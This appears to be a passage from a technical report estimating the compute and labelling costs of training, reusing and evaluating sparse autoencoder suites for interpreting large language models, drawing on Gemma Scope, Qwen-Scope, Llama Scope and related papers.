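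For GPT-4 itself, they fitted the normalised error, which is the fraction of variance unexplained, as a function of the number of latents $M$ and the number active per token $k$. Setting $k = 32$ in their fit, and assuming natural logarithms, gives:

$$\text{error} \approx 1.49\,M^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

The second term is a floor that remains however many latents are added. Gao and colleagues were at first unsure why there should be a floor, and suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise. Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents ($2^{1/0.163}$). The tokens needed for convergence also grow, as $M^{0.65}$, so the halving takes about 1,100 times as much compute ($70^{1.65}$).

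Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a single layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its latents were dead, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens. When the SAE's output replaced the true activations, GPT-4's prediction error rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By a more common measure, which uses the error with the layer's activations set to zero as a baseline, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with pretraining compute because zeroing the activations damages predictions so badly that even a poor SAE scores well by the common measure.

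GPT-4's activation length isn't public, so the FLOP for this run can't be calculated. On the hypothetical model, an SAE of the same width would have an expansion factor of 1,024, and training one for every layer on 40 billion tokens would take 23% of pretraining compute. Sparse kernels could reduce that to about 4%. If the results were like those on GPT-4, replacing the activations at even one layer with the SAE's reconstructions would still lose much of the model's capability.

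Later measurements partly agree with these. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied SAEs to text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a whole document. It reports that error falls as the number of latents to the power of −0.12 to −0.18, and as compute to the power of −0.11 to −0.16. At those rates, halving the error takes roughly 75 to 550 times as much compute. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) repeats the advice that latents must increase with model size, but bases it on Gao and colleagues' measurements.

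Koriagin and colleagues (2026), whose experiments the storage estimates above relied on, also fitted a scaling law. In their fit for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, again with 32 active latents, explained variance levels off at 0.76. This leaves an error floor of 0.24, close to GPT-4's 0.20. But the part of the error that depends on width halves with only about four times as many latents, compared with 70 times for GPT-4. Their SAEs were far narrower and their model much smaller, so it's hard to say which rate would apply to a frontier model. If theirs does, an SAE of moderate width would already be close to the best explained variance possible at that sparsity.

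The suite's share depends heavily on width, which is uncertain. The next table starts from the Gemma Scope recipe and increases $n$ from 3,584 to the hypothetical model's 16,384. The assumption that latents must grow with the square of $n$ is only illustrative, and the token rule uses Gao and colleagues' exponent for GPT-4.

| Assumption | Latents per SAE | Tokens per SAE | Share of pretraining compute |
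|---|---|---|---|
| Latents grow with $n$, tokens fixed | 0.6 million | 8 billion | 2.4% |
| Latents grow with $n$, tokens with $M^{0.65}$ | 0.6 million | 21 billion | 6.5% |
| Latents grow with $n^2$, tokens fixed | 2.7 million | 8 billion | 11% |
| Latents grow with $n^2$, tokens with $M^{0.65}$ | 2.7 million | 58 billion | 80% |

A suite that takes 2% of pretraining compute at a fixed recipe could need compute equal to most of the pretraining budget if the developer wants the same quality as on a small model. With the Qwen-Scope recipe, the same quality target would still take less than 1%, because that recipe starts from such a small share. Sparse kernels could reduce any of these shares up to sixfold.

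### What full coverage would take

Templeton and colleagues looked directly at how well SAEs cover rare concepts, which is hard to judge from average error. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

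They then searched for latents that matched particular concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas, but even the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Scaling Monosemanticity took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often their names appear in a stand-in for the SAE's training data. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, an SAE needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Because the SAEs' training text closely resembled the model's pretraining data, the experiment doesn't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in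 the model's data matters.

Templeton and colleagues add that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, training tokens must grow in proportion to the number of latents, which is an exponent of 1. Gao and colleagues' exponent is lower, at 0.65, but they say this scaling must break down at some point because each latent would otherwise eventually get almost no examples to learn from.

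These results allow a rough estimate for the hypothetical model. A single SAE with a billion latents would have 33 trillion weights, about 85 times as many as the model itself, and would need 2.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per token. Gao and colleagues used about 2,400 tokens per latent for the GPT-4 SAE. At that rate, a billion latents need 2.4 trillion tokens:

$$2.0 \times 10^{14} \times 2.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

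That is nearly seven times the model's pretraining compute, for one layer. If tokens grow only as $M^{0.65}$, the SAE needs about 570 billion tokens and 1.6 times the pretraining compute. Perfect sparse kernels would reduce this to about 27% of the pretraining compute. That is conceivable for one layer but not for all 120, which would take about 32 times the pretraining compute. This estimate also assumes that none of the billion latents die.

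Templeton and colleagues reached the same conclusion without publishing a calculation. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and that this "won't be tenable" without far more efficient algorithms. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a frontier model may need billions or trillions of features.

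"All the features" may not be a sensible target, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that latents often split as SAEs get wider. Their smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. If splitting continues indefinitely, there is no final number of features to reach, and some of the compute goes into finer versions of concepts the developer could already detect. But some of the new latents were for concepts a smaller SAE had missed, such as a group for earthquakes that appeared only in the two wider SAEs.

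An SAE can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together specify New York City. A developer who wants to steer a chatbot's language or sort toxic text can probably ignore most rare concepts. But a safety team that wants to rule out an unexpected goal or a rare dangerous skill can't know beforehand whether the relevant concept is common enough to have a latent. An SAE that covers common concepts could take a hundredth of a percent of pretraining compute and be quite useful, but the lack of a latent for a rare concept wouldn't be good evidence that the model lacks that concept.

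### Mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and long contexts

For a mixture of experts, the number of active parameters replaces $12Ln^2$ in the formula. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.3 billion active parameters, while $12Ln^2$ gives 2.4 billion, so using $12Ln^2$ again makes the result somewhat too high. The number of latents is more uncertain, because the inactive experts may hold concepts of their own. Using the Qwen Team's larger expansion factor of 64 for both SAEs in the Qwen-Scope recipe would raise the hypothetical model's share from 0.009% to 0.036%.

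Reinforcement learning trains a model further by having it generate answers and rewarding the good ones. This adds to the developer's total training compute, so the suite's share of that total falls. But it may also create behaviour that barely appears in pretraining text, which would require extra activations from conversations or long chains of reasoning. Templeton and colleagues left chat-formatted text out of their SAE training data and count this as a limitation, though they regard it as superficial. Their latents responded to images even though the SAEs were trained only on text. However, according to the notes for *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, its 50-million-token checkpoints reconstruct the model's "thinking" text better than the final versions, which had trained on more code, so a dictionary can get worse on reasoning text as its training continues.

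Long contexts increase the compute needed to produce the activations. An SAE processes each token separately, so its own compute doesn't change, but the language model's attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. With ordinary attention, a context of $c$ tokens increases the compute of a forward pass by a fraction of about $c/(12n)$. With a context of a million tokens, the hypothetical model's forward pass takes about six times as much compute. Under the Qwen-Scope recipe, the forward pass would then add 38% to the SAEs' compute instead of 6%.

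With long contexts, getting enough variety in the training data is likely to be the harder problem. Gao and colleagues trained on contexts of only 64 tokens and suspected that these were too short to show the most interesting behaviour. At a million tokens per context, the Qwen-Scope budget of half a billion tokens would cover 500 documents. A developer studying long-context behaviour would therefore have to train on far more tokens, or sample a few positions from each of many documents and still run the model over every document in full.

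## Can an old dictionary be reused, or a new one trained more cheaply?

If a developer has only post-trained a model further, the base model's dictionaries often still work, and a short fine-tuning run can fix most of what goes wrong. On Mistral 7B, fine-tuning needed 160 times fewer tokens than training from scratch. The reduction is smaller after a new pretraining run. Starting from another model's dictionary can halve the training compute, and sharing SAEs between similar layers reduces it by about as much. However, an old dictionary has no latents for concepts that only the new model has, which may be the ones a safety team is looking for.

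### After new post-training

A simple test of reuse is to insert a base model's SAE into the chat model made from it and compare it with an SAE trained on the chat model. The table shows this comparison for Mistral 7B, using SAEs with about 131,000 latents halfway through the network. The outliers are activation vectors several times longer than average. They occur on less than 1% of tokens, mostly line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

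| SAE inserted into the chat model | Outliers | L0 | Explained variance | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's SAE, unchanged | left out | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat model's own SAE | left out | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Base model's SAE, unchanged | included | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Base model's SAE, fine-tuned | included | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| Chat model's own SAE | included | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

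Without the outliers, the old SAE harms the chat model's predictions barely more than the new one does, although it explains less of the variance and uses more latents. Including the outliers halves its explained variance, because the calculation squares each error and a few very long vectors therefore outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

The fine-tuning run used 5 million tokens, while the chat model's own SAE was trained on 800 million. The short run takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, counting the $12nM$ rule plus half a forward pass through Mistral. At 50% utilisation, one H100 would finish it in a little over two minutes, compared with about six hours for training from scratch. The fine-tuned SAE still explains slightly less variance, but part of that gap comes from its lower L0. This was a first attempt with untuned settings, and the test used ordinary documents instead of chats.

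Qwen1.5 0.5B gave similar results, but on Gemma 1 2B the base model's SAE failed. The base and chat versions of Gemma 1 2B have unusually different weights, which probably explains the failure. Comparing two sets of weights takes almost no compute, so it is a sensible check before reusing a dictionary, though two successes and one failure are too few to set a threshold.

Lieberum and colleagues found further evidence on Gemma 2 9B that SAEs can be reused. They trained new SAEs at three layers of the instruction-tuned model and had that model write 1,024 responses. Replacing the residual stream with reconstructions from the base model's SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than using reconstructions from the new ones. The comparison may favor the base model's SAEs, because the new ones were also trained on pretraining documents, wrapped in chat formatting, rather than real conversations.

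The old SAEs scored less well on the fraction of variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that post-training mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already had, and adds some chat-specific concepts that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, an SAE that missed the new concepts would reconstruct the activations less accurately without raising the loss much.

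### A lower loss does not show a better fit

He et al. tested their residual-stream SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction-tuned model, using about 4,000 chat histories. Loss and sparsity did not worsen significantly except at the last layer. At the same sparsity, one SAE at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model.

An SAE is unlikely to fit a model it has never seen better than the one it was trained on. Delta LM loss depends on both the size of the reconstruction error and how much that error disturbs the prediction, and some text is easy to predict even from inaccurate activations. He et al. give this explanation, saying that the chat task is probably more robust to the SAE's errors.

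In a more extreme case from the Mistral tests, the chat model's own SAE explained only 62.6% of the variance on the users' prompts, yet inserting it lowered the loss by 0.08. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict the user's words, so the loss on those words is hard to interpret. Comparing two SAEs on the same model and text avoids most of this problem. He and colleagues had no SAE trained on the instruction-tuned Llama, so their test shows that the old SAEs do little damage to that model, but not how much better a new one would be.

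Some releases mainly extend the context a model can handle. He et al. trained SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the L0 rose from 50 to 55. That loss is modest, but the test used the same language model throughout. A developer who extends the context also trains the model further, and the test doesn't cover the effect of that training.

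### Fine-tuning as the standard method

McDougall and colleagues started every SAE for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models from the base model's SAE and continued training on chats. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the matching Gemma model generated the responses.

They say that the old weights speed up convergence and stabilise the sparsity, and that the new SAEs can be compared directly with the old ones. They assert the saving without reporting how many tokens the fine-tuning took or comparing it with a run from scratch. The 160-fold reduction on Mistral was measured, but only on a single layer of that one model.

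Fine-tuning would save a lot of compute if 5 million tokens were enough for every dictionary. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries that cover every layer together need about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP per billion tokens. Fine-tuning them all on 5 million tokens would take 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 60 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. Even with 20 times as many tokens, a developer could redo the suite after each round of post-training using about 1,200 H100-hours.

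### After a new pretraining run

A new pretraining run gives the model new coordinates, so an old dictionary needs a translation before it can help. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant vector. This is called stitching. Suppose $x$ is an activation in the old model and $y$ is the new model's activation for the same token. A developer fits one map in each direction:

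$$y \approx Ax + b, \qquad x \approx By + c$$

The old encoder can then read the new model's activations through $B$, and $A$ carries the old decoder's directions into the new model:

$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}B, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = A\,W_{\text{dec}}$$

The maps have 16.5 million weights in total when they connect activations of 2,304 and 3,584 numbers, the sizes in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. That is less than 2% of the weights in an SAE with 131,072 latents on the 9B model.

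Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from smaller to larger models and used them as starting points for further training. They report that this can cut the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by 50%. Latents for meaning transferred noticeably differently from latents for text structure, while certain classes of functional latents kept their roles.

Further training is also necessary because a map from 2,304 dimensions can reach at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in the larger space. All the transferred decoder directions lie in that part, so the SAE can't express anything in the other 1,280 dimensions until training changes its weights. This limit doesn't apply when both models' activations have the same number of dimensions. But Chen and colleagues' result concerns models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how well an SAE carries over from one generation of models to the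 next.

The 50% reduction also requires an existing SAE for the small model. A developer who releases several sizes at once would have to train the small model's suite too, though they may have wanted it anyway. Halving the compute would bring the Gemma 2 9B suite from 9.6% of pretraining compute to about 5%. For a suite like Qwen-Scope, which takes less than 0.01%, the extra engineering is probably not worth it.

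### One set of latents for several models

Ognev and colleagues aim to reuse the labels as well as the weights. They trained a joint SAE for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because these models split text into different tokens, the researchers first group the tokens into stretches that cover the same text in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500, for example, should stand for the same concept in every model.

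To encourage each latent to mean the same thing in every model, the program scales the four models' latent scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and activates the same 128 latents in all four. Each decoder must also reconstruct its own model's activation from the other models' latent values. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents, so that people can later use the SAE with one model at a time.

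Used this way, the joint SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The ratio of the two is the 96.6% that Ognev and colleagues report (0.803 ÷ 0.831). The share of the loss recovered was also close, at 95.7% against 96.3%. The penalty was larger on a stricter measure, which compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. Those probabilities shifted 20% more than with separate SAEs on average, and 66% more for Qwen3 (calculated from the published values).

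To add another model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the existing latents and train a new encoder and decoder to match the latents that the original models select. They describe this as efficient and report reconstruction close to that of a dedicated SAE.

However, the new encoder and decoder have as many weights as a whole SAE of the same width. The four models share the numbering and meaning of the latents, but no large weight matrix. Training on a token therefore takes the same $12nM$ FLOP as before, and the developer must also run the original models to see which latents they select. The developer can save compute only by training on fewer tokens.

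The clearer saving comes from reusing labels, which could save more money than reusing weights if the old labels remain valid. *Group-SAE* notes that labelling latents can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model does the work. By comparison, training one SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B takes about 25 H100-hours, or $50 to $100 at the rental prices assumed earlier. Ognev and colleagues found that shared labels scored about as well as labels for separate SAEs, but they compared only latents whose labels had already passed a clarity test.

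### One SAE for several layers

*Group-SAE* reduces the number of SAEs in a new suite. Neighbouring layers change the residual stream only a little, so one SAE may work for several of them. The method measures the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers and groups the most similar layers. It then trains one SAE per group, drawing each activation from a randomly chosen layer in that group. Each SAE trains on 1 billion activations, however many layers it covers.

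Using fewer groups saves more compute but loses more quality. The method finds the largest distance between any two layers in each group and averages these distances across groups. It then uses the smallest number of groups that keeps the average below 0.2, above which quality fell faster in the experiments.

The table gives the published results for three Pythia models. The last two columns compare the grouped SAEs with narrower SAEs trained on every layer with the same total compute.

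| Model | Groups | FLOP, one SAE per layer | FLOP, grouped | Saving | Variance unexplained, grouped | Variance unexplained, narrower SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| Pythia 410M | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 |
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 |

Compared with full-width SAEs on every layer, grouping raised the fraction of variance unexplained by about 0.015 and the damage to the model's predictions by about 0.6 percentage points of the original loss. The damage was 5.9% to 6.4% of the loss with grouped SAEs and 7.1% to 8.1% with narrower ones. Dividing the layers into groups of equal size limited this damage nearly as well as clustering did, and better on Pythia 160M. But it left about as much variance unexplained as the narrower SAEs did (0.114, 0.145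 and 0.189 for the three models). Sharing SAEs is therefore enough to limit the damage to predictions, while the better reconstruction seems to depend on grouping the layers by similarity.

These savings may not apply to a broader suite. The experiments cover only the residual stream, which changes slowly from layer to layer because each layer adds to what is already there. Attention and MLP outputs are those additions, so there is less reason to expect them to be similar in neighbouring layers. In a suite with three sites per layer, halving only the number of residual-stream SAEs would save about a sixth of the compute. The last layer also needed its own SAE, and the largest model tested had only a billion parameters.

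A developer who wants a separate SAE for every layer can still use the weights of one SAE to start training the next. *Group-SAE* cites earlier work by some of the same researchers in which SAEs transferred to both earlier and later layers, with worse results when the layers were farther apart. It doesn't give a figure for the compute saved.

Zeng and colleagues use a single SAE that reads whichever layer matters most for each token. They report that, surprisingly, replacing the original activations with the SAE's output lowered the prediction loss by 0.20 with 64 active latents. They attribute this to the SAE removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But their method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, and that token isn't available when the model makes a prediction. Some of the improvement could come from that choice, so the lower loss is weak evidence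 that one SAE can replace a suite.

### Cheaper training for the remaining dictionaries

Even with sparse kernels, the encoder has to score every latent. A Switch SAE avoids this by dividing the latents among several small SAEs, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and using a router to send each activation to just one of them. If 131,072 latents were split evenly among eight SAEs, the encoder would score only 16,384 per token. On Gemma 2 9B, this would cut the dense training compute from 5.6 × 10⁹ to about 0.7 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, plus a negligible amount for the router (arithmetic).

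The eightfold saving assumes equal total width, which doesn't guarantee equal quality. If a concept occurs in activations that go to different parts, each of those parts needs its own latent for it, so the SAE covers fewer concepts than its width suggests. The weights also still need the same amount of memory. He et al. call this approach promising and expect significant savings, but didn't use it for Llama Scope.

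For dictionaries that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues start from already trained single-layer SAEs. Joining these SAEs directly produced duplicates, because the same concept often had a latent in several layers. They therefore choose latents from each SAE in turn, starting at the earliest layer. Each time they choose a latent, they exclude the most similar latent in every later layer, comparing the earlier latent's decoder with the later latent's encoder. Training begins with a high target for the number of active latents and lowers it over 50,000 steps.

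McDougall and colleagues say that starting a crosscoder from single-layer SAEs shortens training, since single-layer SAEs are easier to train in parallel. They found that the crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values. This suggests that the starting weights were useful, but it doesn't measure the time saved. Each new model also needs its own single-layer SAEs first.

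Short end-to-end fine-tuning improves a dictionary after its normal training. The developer inserts the reconstruction into the language model and trains the SAE to preserve the model's next-token probabilities as well as the activations. McDougall and colleagues used this objective for a select few dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

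MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term.

This training takes more compute per token because the gradients must pass through the language model. For an SAE halfway through Gemma 2 9B, a full forward pass, a second forward pass through the upper half and a backward pass through that half take about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Adding the SAE's own training brings the total to over seven times the SAE's usual compute per token. Fine-tuning on 1% of the usual number of tokens would therefore add about 7% to the SAE's total training compute. This could be worthwhile if it let the developer stop the main training earlier, but McDougall and colleagues don't report how many tokens the fine-tuning replaces.

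### What a reused dictionary can miss

If post-training teaches a model a concept that the base model didn't have, an unchanged dictionary has no latent for it. The encoder may represent the new direction as a mixture of old latents, in which case people who rely on the old labels will misinterpret it. Otherwise the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, which nobody has labelled.

A reused dictionary could get good transfer scores even if it missed every new concept. Explained variance would hardly change, as with rare concepts lost from a small activation buffer. Missing a concept that appears on one token in a million, and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, lowers it by 0.00001 percentage points. The loss would probably hardly change either, since Lieberum and colleagues' explanation of their own results assumes that the new chat concepts have little effect on it.

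*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows that a little fine-tuning can change SAE latents a lot. Chopra fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and applied the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs before and after. After 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with those from before fine-tuning, but the similarity of the latents had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the latents' similarity was 0.874.

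The SAE's thresholds may help explain the difference between 0.960 and 0.557. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the new vector has a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of its length (√(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28), and thresholds can turn a moderate change like this into many latents switching on or off. Chopra regards the drop as a real change in the model's representations, but latent similarity can't show whether the model is using its old concepts differently or the old SAE is misrepresenting new ones. Training an SAE on the fine-tuned model would help separate these explanations.

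An unchanged dictionary has one advantage for this kind of comparison, which is that any change in the latents must come from the model or the text. If a developer trains a new SAE after each update, some latents will differ because of the random seed. Chopra used a fixed SAE to look up which latents had changed, and found that some had nothing to do with the training task. If a dangerous change consists of the model using an existing concept more often, an old dictionary may be the better way to find it.

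Crosscoders are better suited to finding new concepts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how crosscoders learn one dictionary over the base and chat models together, which lets researchers follow concepts that shift or emerge during fine-tuning. A crosscoder for two models needs an encoder and a decoder for each, so it has twice as many weights as an SAE of the same width and takes $24nM$ FLOP per token. It also needs activations from both models. The developer would therefore use at least twice the compute needed for a new SAE at that site.

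As a compromise, a developer could add latents to the old dictionary by freezing the old SAE and training a small one on its reconstruction error, using text from the new model. For Gemma 2 9B, running the old SAE with 131,072 latents and training 8,192 extra ones takes about 2.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, or 40% of the compute for training a full SAE. The old latents would keep their labels, so people would have to label only the new ones. This method can't detect a new concept that the old latents already reconstruct well, even if their labels misdescribe it.

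The shortest fine-tuning runs save the most compute but are also the most likely to miss rare concepts, since 5 million tokens contain only about five examples of a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the text. A few million tokens from conversations designed to provoke deception or dangerous requests could contain many more examples of the relevant concepts than billions of tokens of ordinary text. This only works for behaviour someone has thought to provoke, so a long run on varied text is still more likely to reveal something unexpected.

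## What must be rechecked once the new dictionary exists?

After training a new suite, a developer still has to measure how well it reconstructs the activations, label its latents, locate the latents that earlier results relied on, and repeat the experiments on the model. A standard set of automatic tests takes about 2 H100-hours per dictionary. At published prices, labelling 30 million latents costs from $5,000 to nearly $4 million. At the higher prices, labelling the latents costs far more than training them. Locating those used in earlier results and repeating the experiments take little compute, but probably a lot of people's time.

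### Reconstruction and prediction loss

Measuring delta LM loss takes little compute. On the sample of 2.1 million tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used, evaluating one SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, mostly to run the model with the SAE inserted. That is under 90 seconds on an H100 at 50% utilisation. Evaluating all 126 sites takes about three hours, compared with about 3,200 H100-hours to train the SAEs (all calculated).

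Explained variance comes almost free with this test, but it can be badly misleading. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first one in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that these massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE that gets this direction right scores well even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance and FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, then:

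$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

"Content" here means everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and the content error is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

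Those were small SAEs trained on 5 million activations, so the 33% says little about a large suite. But Delisle and Tan also measured the ratio of content error to total error in the released suites:

| Suite | Median content error ÷ total error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without extreme activations | about 1.03 |

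The Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length before training but didn't publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations at the early and middle layers they tested and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. So explained variance is a reasonable score for Qwen-Scope on filtered activations but close to meaningless on unfiltered ones. The ratio alone doesn't measure quality, since an SAE can have a ratio of 1 and reconstruct everything equally badly.

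This matters most for a suite trained with little compute that a developer accepts based on the share of total variance it explains. With a ratio of 98.8, a suite that explains 99.9% of the total variance leaves about 10% of the content unexplained. If shorter training doubled the content error to 20%, the share of total variance explained would fall only to 99.8% (calculated), and nobody would reject a suite over that difference.

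The remedy takes almost no compute. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations, and with such an estimate a developer can report the content error separately. Dropping the first token is less reliable. It lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the developer has to check each new model. The developer can also remove PC1 before training and add it back to the SAE's output, which reduced the content error by between 0.8% and 33.9% across the ten models.

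### Can benchmarks tell good dictionaries from bad ones?

SAEBench is the usual set of tests for qualities that reconstruction doesn't measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of these tests. Running them on four SAEs with five random seeds took about 40 H100-hours and $30 in fees for a commercial language model, or about 2 H100-hours and $1.50 for each SAE and seed.

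Testing SAEs can take more compute than training them when the training runs are short. Testing each of Gemma Scope's 2,000 or so SAEs once would take about 4,000 H100-hours, or 12% of the 34,000 that training takes at 50% utilisation. For Qwen-Scope's 544 SAEs, testing would take about 1,090 H100-hours, more than twice the 430 for training. In Chanin's own project, training 16 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B took about 84 H100-hours, and testing them at many points during training took 500 to 650.

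The tests ask different questions about an SAE:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a handful of latents to recognise a property such as the language of a text. A newer version, sae-probes, does this with 113 datasets instead of 5.
- The automated labelling test has one language model label some latents and another predict from the labels where they fire.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one fact about something, such as a city's country, and checks that the other facts stay the same.
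- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes the latents for an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, from a classifier that wrongly relies on it.

Chanin ran them on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and on two deliberately broken versions of it. One had its decoder directions shuffled, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0.

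| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

An SAE with a shuffled decoder is useless for steering, because turning up its latent for Chinese text would add an unrelated direction. It still passes sparse probing, sae-probes and automated labelling, because these tests use only the encoder. A random SAE also scores higher on these tests than most people would expect.

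TPP and SCR catch the shuffled decoder, but Chanin advises against using either. With 500 latents removed, both scores fall as training goes on, as if an untrained SAE were better. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations built from known directions. SCR's correlation with how well an SAE had recovered those directions was +0.65 with 10 latents removed and −0.64 with 500 removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation with 10 removed was about zero. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs had room to learn.

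RAVEL is the only one of the six that both examines the decoder and gives fairly stable scores, but SAEBench's version uses examples written for Gemma 2 2B, so someone has to write and check new examples for every other model. Software can also break between releases. Chanin had to patch RAVEL because an update to a common model library changed what one function returns.

The tests are poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores could separate the variants from the noise with confidence. Four of those were plain reconstruction scores, and the other three were two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's measure of whether other facts stay the same. A developer can use the benchmarks to catch a broken dictionary, but one run of each is unlikely to show whether a recipe that uses slightly less compute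 has made the dictionary slightly worse.

Comparing a new suite with the previous model's suite is even harder, because a difference in scores could come from the language model, the dictionary or both. On sae-probes with five latents, for example, the SAEs that Chanin tested scored 0.80 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 on GPT-2 small.

### What do labels cost?

A new latent is identified only by a number, so a person or a model has to work out what it responds to. The usual method collects passages on which the latent fires, marks the active tokens and asks a language model for a short description. A language model then tests the description by predicting which other passages activate the latent (detection) or by judging whether marked tokens fit the description (fuzzing). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this approach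 to millions of latents.

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI published prices for describing latents automatically in July 2024. A million descriptions cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, or $3,400 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing each description on five passages added $125 or $2,540, respectively. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tested more thoroughly, using 100 passages for detection and 100 for fuzzing. Describing and testing its 540 latents cost about $50, including $45 for testing.

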